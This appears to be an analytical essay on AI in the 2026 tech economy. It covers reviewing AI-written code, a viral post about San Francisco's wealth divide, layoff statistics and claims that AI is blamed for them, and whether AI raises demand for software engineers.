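Incentives explain the pattern better than laziness does. Character alone wouldn't obviously explain why the problem clusters in large, old companies, where managers are more likely to judge people by numbers. But incentives can't explain everything, because engineers with the same targets still behave differently, and Das also mentioned differences in talent.

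The commenters whom Phoenix quotes wanted to reduce the reviewer's work. Erik Rekola wrote, "Make the result verifiable by something other than a tired human." He had rebuilt a project with an agent and used two independent checks to compare the results before and after. Phoenix would have engineers specify what the code must do before AI writes it, and block any change that fails automated tests. He would also make people who submit unread code responsible for fixing it when it breaks. This last idea is probably the best, since it needs no new technology and gives people a reason to read their own pull requests.

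Automated tests catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, the tests may pass anyway. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that engineers can't delegate understanding to AI and that nobody can take responsibility for software they don't understand. He accepts unread code in prototypes and in programs people make for their own use, where less is at stake. Phoenix, who sells a book on building with Claude Code, partly agrees. He maintains about 350,000 lines of code alone, and says the parts he approved without understanding give him trouble at two in the morning.

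Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. Their paper came out in May 2026, before the strongest current models. Better AI reviewers could clear the craftsmen's review queues, but they would also take over the work that still sets the craftsmen apart. The identity crisis might then get worse even as their hours improved.

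## His claim that the AI boom leaves most technology workers behind

On 16 May 2026, five weeks before he wrote about exhausted reviewers, Das posted that San Francisco felt "pretty frenetic" and that the "divide in outcomes is the worst I've ever seen". He described a wider unhappiness among technology workers, which he linked mainly to money. The post had almost a thousand responses by the following afternoon.

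### What the post claims

Das gave a rough AI estimate that about 10,000 founders and employees of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Meta had each made well over $20 million in the past five years. He did not publish his calculations.

The total is at least possible, since 10,000 people with $20 million each would own $200 billion between them, an eighth of what Anthropic alone was worth in November. But this doesn't show how many people share the money. The Decoder mentions that OpenAI reportedly made 75 people worth $30 million each in autumn 2025, and it would take more than 130 groups that size to reach 10,000 people. In May, much of this wealth was also in private-company shares, which are hard to sell.

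Das also stated as a fact that "layoffs are in full swing", but most of his other claims are about feelings. He wrote that everyone outside the rich group feels they could work in a well-paid job, earning less than $500,000 a year, "for their whole life and never get there". He said many software engineers feel that their life's skill is no longer useful. Middle managers, in his account, feel paralysed because they have families and no special AI skills, and can see companies cutting jobs like theirs. He added that even the winners lack purpose, including some who went from under $150,000 to over $50 million in a few years.

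People can sincerely feel this way and still be wrong about their prospects. Das also left out the large group in between, such as an engineer with $3 million in shares, who isn't set for life by Das's standard but isn't in any danger either.

Das expected many readers to "scoff at the champagne problems", according to Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate*, and explained that what counts as well-off elsewhere is "bang average here".

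### Saving $20 million from a salary

Suppose an engineer saves $150,000 a year and invests it at an annual return of r above inflation. After n years, the savings are worth $150,000 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r. At a 5% return, they reach $20 million after about 42 years, when someone who started at 22 would be 64. At 3%, it takes about 54 years, until age 76.

Few people could save that much. Kierra Dotson, a newsletter writer who commented on the debate, gave the median salary as $136,000, which is less than the engineer in this example saves each year. To reach $20 million in 20 years at a 5% annual return, the engineer would have to save about $605,000 a year, more than the whole salary Das had in mind, so he is right that almost nobody gets there on a salary.

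But $20 million is a strange definition of "retirement wealth". At a 3% return, it pays $600,000 a year before tax without shrinking, which is more than these workers earn. The median American household earns $83,730 a year, according to Moneywise. At the same return, a fund of $2.8 million would pay that much, and the engineer who saves $150,000 a year would have it in 15 years.

A better reason to care about the gap is that the rich and the merely well-paid compete for the same homes. Maxwell (2026), in *The ‘AI Elite’ Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers Feel...*, relays a New York Times report about a couple who together earn well into the mid-six figures and spent three months searching for a home in San Francisco. An engineer on the same salary as before can afford less housing when thousands of neighbours become multimillionaires. Maxwell adds that earlier arrivals like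 this couple probably pushed up rents themselves.

People with ordinary incomes feel this far more. CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026) describes a food pantry with more than 200 people on its waiting list, a couple of miles from the big AI companies' offices. Das's post is not about the city's poor.

### The permanent underclass and the replies

Das wrote that young people especially talk about a "permanent underclass". The writer Jasmine Sun describes this as the theory that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, anyone without capital would have nothing to sell. Moneywise, citing The New Yorker, traces the fear to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. People also use the phrase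 jokingly, and some on X have suggested that using a notetaking app is a sign of belonging to the underclass.

Amadeo Pellicce, a product lead at the coding company Replit, replied that there is no permanent underclass because "Labor can always create capital" by making something people want, and that AI only makes this faster. His reply is good advice for 2026, but it doesn't answer the theory, which is about a time when labour is worth nothing. Replit also sells tools to people who hope to build something. Das had mentioned such people in his post and thought their rush to create AI products was often a side effect of the anxiety.

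Others thought wealth was the wrong goal. Jaya Gupta, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, wrote that the rich "cannot monopolize joy, taste, friendship, beauty". In TechCrunch's *The haves and have nots of the AI gold rush*, the entrepreneur Deva Hazarika calls most of the people in the post "incredibly fortunate" and says they can simply choose to be happy. That may be true of someone earning $400,000 in a secure job, but it is less helpful to someone who has just lost their job.

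Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, didn't think the mood had much to do with money. He knew many people who had done very well from AI and many who had missed out, and both groups were frenetic because they expected something enormous in the next few years. Das's account of unhappy winners partly supports this, since people who only wanted money should have calmed down once they had it. But the winners in Das's post seem to suffer from sudden wealth and a lack of purpose, and he doesn't say they fear AI.

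Alberto Romero, in *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology*, trusts the post's account of how such people feel, but thinks they live in a bubble. He advises readers to use the AI tools that exist and ignore ideas such as the permanent underclass, which he says nobody can do anything about. Romero lives in Spain and sees "literally no trace of AI anywhere" when he goes out. That is weak evidence about jobs, because he wouldn't see on the street that a company had stopped hiring.

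Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager who wrote a book about Silicon Valley, thought Das had captured the city's "ruthless boom/bust, winner-take-all competition". An unnamed user quoted by TechCrunch said that the same technology was now both "the lottery ticket & the thing eating your fallback". Another commenter noted that people could sit out the dot-com boom of the 1990s and keep their accounting jobs. If that is the difference between the two booms, whether AI is really destroying ordinary jobs matters much more than missing a fortune.

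Das answered his critics in a text message to Business Insider. He acknowledged that some had told him to "quit your whining", but insisted that "the anxiety everyone feels is real", in the Bay Area and outside it. He said many San Franciscans had thanked him for saying in public what they discussed in private. People who agree with a post are more likely to thank its author, so these thanks don't show how common the anxiety is.

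He called the divide "just a side-effect of capitalism" because people adopt each new technology faster than the last, so fortunes also grow faster. That could explain why fortunes grow so quickly, but not why so few people get the money. He advised patience, since the biggest winners had been doing AI research since 2013 or 2014, before it was fashionable. But he considered only patient people whose field took off, and plenty of others spent the same decade on something that didn't. Patience is also poor advice for anyone who believes the time to build wealth is running out.

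### Whether AI is causing the layoffs

Layoffs were rising when Das wrote. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Its monthly total doubled from 48,307 in February to more than 97,000 in May, according to IANS's *AI Becomes Top Cause of US Job Cuts in 2026* (2026), and employers blamed AI for nearly 40% of the May cuts. *No One’s Happy in Silicon Valley, Menlo Ventures Partner Says* reported the day after Das's post that Cloudflare and Coinbase had recently cited AI as a reason for layoffs.

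Job cuts at technology companies then slowed. The companies announced about 123,000 cuts in the first five months of the year, or nearly 25,000 a month. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives a total of 178,450 by the end of November, so the average from June was only about 9,000 a month. The total was still 16% higher than in the same months of 2025, while cuts in the whole economy were 41% lower, mostly because the government had cut so many jobs the year before. These figures count planned cuts rather than completed dismissals, and those for technology companies include recruiters and sales staff as well as engineers.

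The count of cuts due to AI is less reliable, since it depends on the reasons employers give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger figures, gives 142,393 for January to November, or 21% of all cuts. November had 20,992, more than 16 times as many as October. A few large announcements probably explain most of the jump, since AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month.

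Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most such stories in software are AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Their main example is Block, the company behind Cash App. In February, it announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI now allowed "smaller and flatter teams". But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay.

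Snap's chief executive also gave AI as the main reason for about 1,000 layoffs in April. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in its augmented reality division and affected many kinds of job, whereas cuts due to AI should fall on programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to the company's new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". He was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordination. That fits what Das wrote about middle managers, but not the idea that AI is to blame.

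New York State's layoff notices offer a rare check on what companies say about layoffs. Employers must file one before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has had a box for "technological innovation or automation", followed by a menu where they can specify AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, in a notice covering 46 of the about 25,000 workers in all the notices, or 0.2%.

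These figures probably understate the effect of AI. A company may please investors by crediting AI in a press release, but it gains nothing by admitting it to a labour department. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies might under-report. The figures also cover only one state, and it isn't California, where most of Das's San Francisco readers work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The hiring managers were giving a pretext, but many of the executives may sincerely have expected AI to do the work. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thinks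 chief executives are prone to overestimating AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and never see the other 90% of the work. If an engineer loses a job because an executive overestimated AI, AI is still part of the cause.

Some losses have a clearer link to AI. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, both laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead. AI led to these layoffs by drawing customers away, without having to do the employees' jobs. Companies that sell AI also move staff budgets from older products to newer ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as ordinary restructuring.

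The kinds of companies blaming AI for layoffs have changed since their essay came out in June. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that collects the figures, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. This plan is harder to dismiss as an excuse for a bad quarter because it names a department and spans several years, though the company may not carry it out.

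### Whether AI raises demand for engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that AI may increase the number of software engineers. If software becomes cheaper to make, customers will want more of it, and someone still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

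Whether AI reduces engineering employment depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose AI halves the engineering time needed to build a piece of software, engineers are the only cost, and the price falls by half. If customers then buy twice as much, employment stays the same. With a price elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 2.8 times as much and employment rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and employment falls by 29%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a strong response because the world's demand for code has grown enormously since 1950, whereas its demand for food has not, which is why farm machinery destroyed so many farm jobs.

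David George, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the same case for the whole economy in an essay published 11 days before Das's post. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the essay in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. George calls talk of a permanent underclass a new version of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. He points out that spreadsheets put about a million bookkeepers out of work but added about 1.5 million financial analysts.

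However, the bookkeepers didn't necessarily become the analysts, and a new job doesn't support a 50-year-old engineer if someone else gets it. The economist Anton Korinek makes a more basic objection that if AI eventually matches people at everything, "labor itself becomes optional", because AI could do the new kinds of work too. George's examples all involve machines that did one kind of work and left people plenty of others.

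Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI, and public fear of job losses could lead to regulation and slow sales. Menlo is in much the same position, yet Das has been far gloomier in public, so a stake in AI doesn't determine what an investor says about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics, but they have a newsletter and a book to promote, both based on the idea that AI is a normal technology.

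The evidence on demand is mixed so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If it would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, for instance, it would be up 6% after three years instead of 16%. The economists couldn't count engineers who became self-employed, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

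A partial recovery in job advertisements for software developers suggests that engineering skill still has value. By October, American advertisements for developers on Indeed were almost 15% above their late February 2025 level, while advertisements overall had fallen 7%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, said that companies still need developers to supervise automated coding and help clients adopt new tools.

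The new demand is selective, though. Senior jobs made up 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software job advertisements in April mentioned AI. Developers who are neither senior nor good with AI may hardly have noticed a recovery. Hiring Lab, Indeed's research department, also found that software advertisements in June were still 27.5% below their level just before the pandemic, whereas advertisements overall had returned to about their pre-pandemic level.
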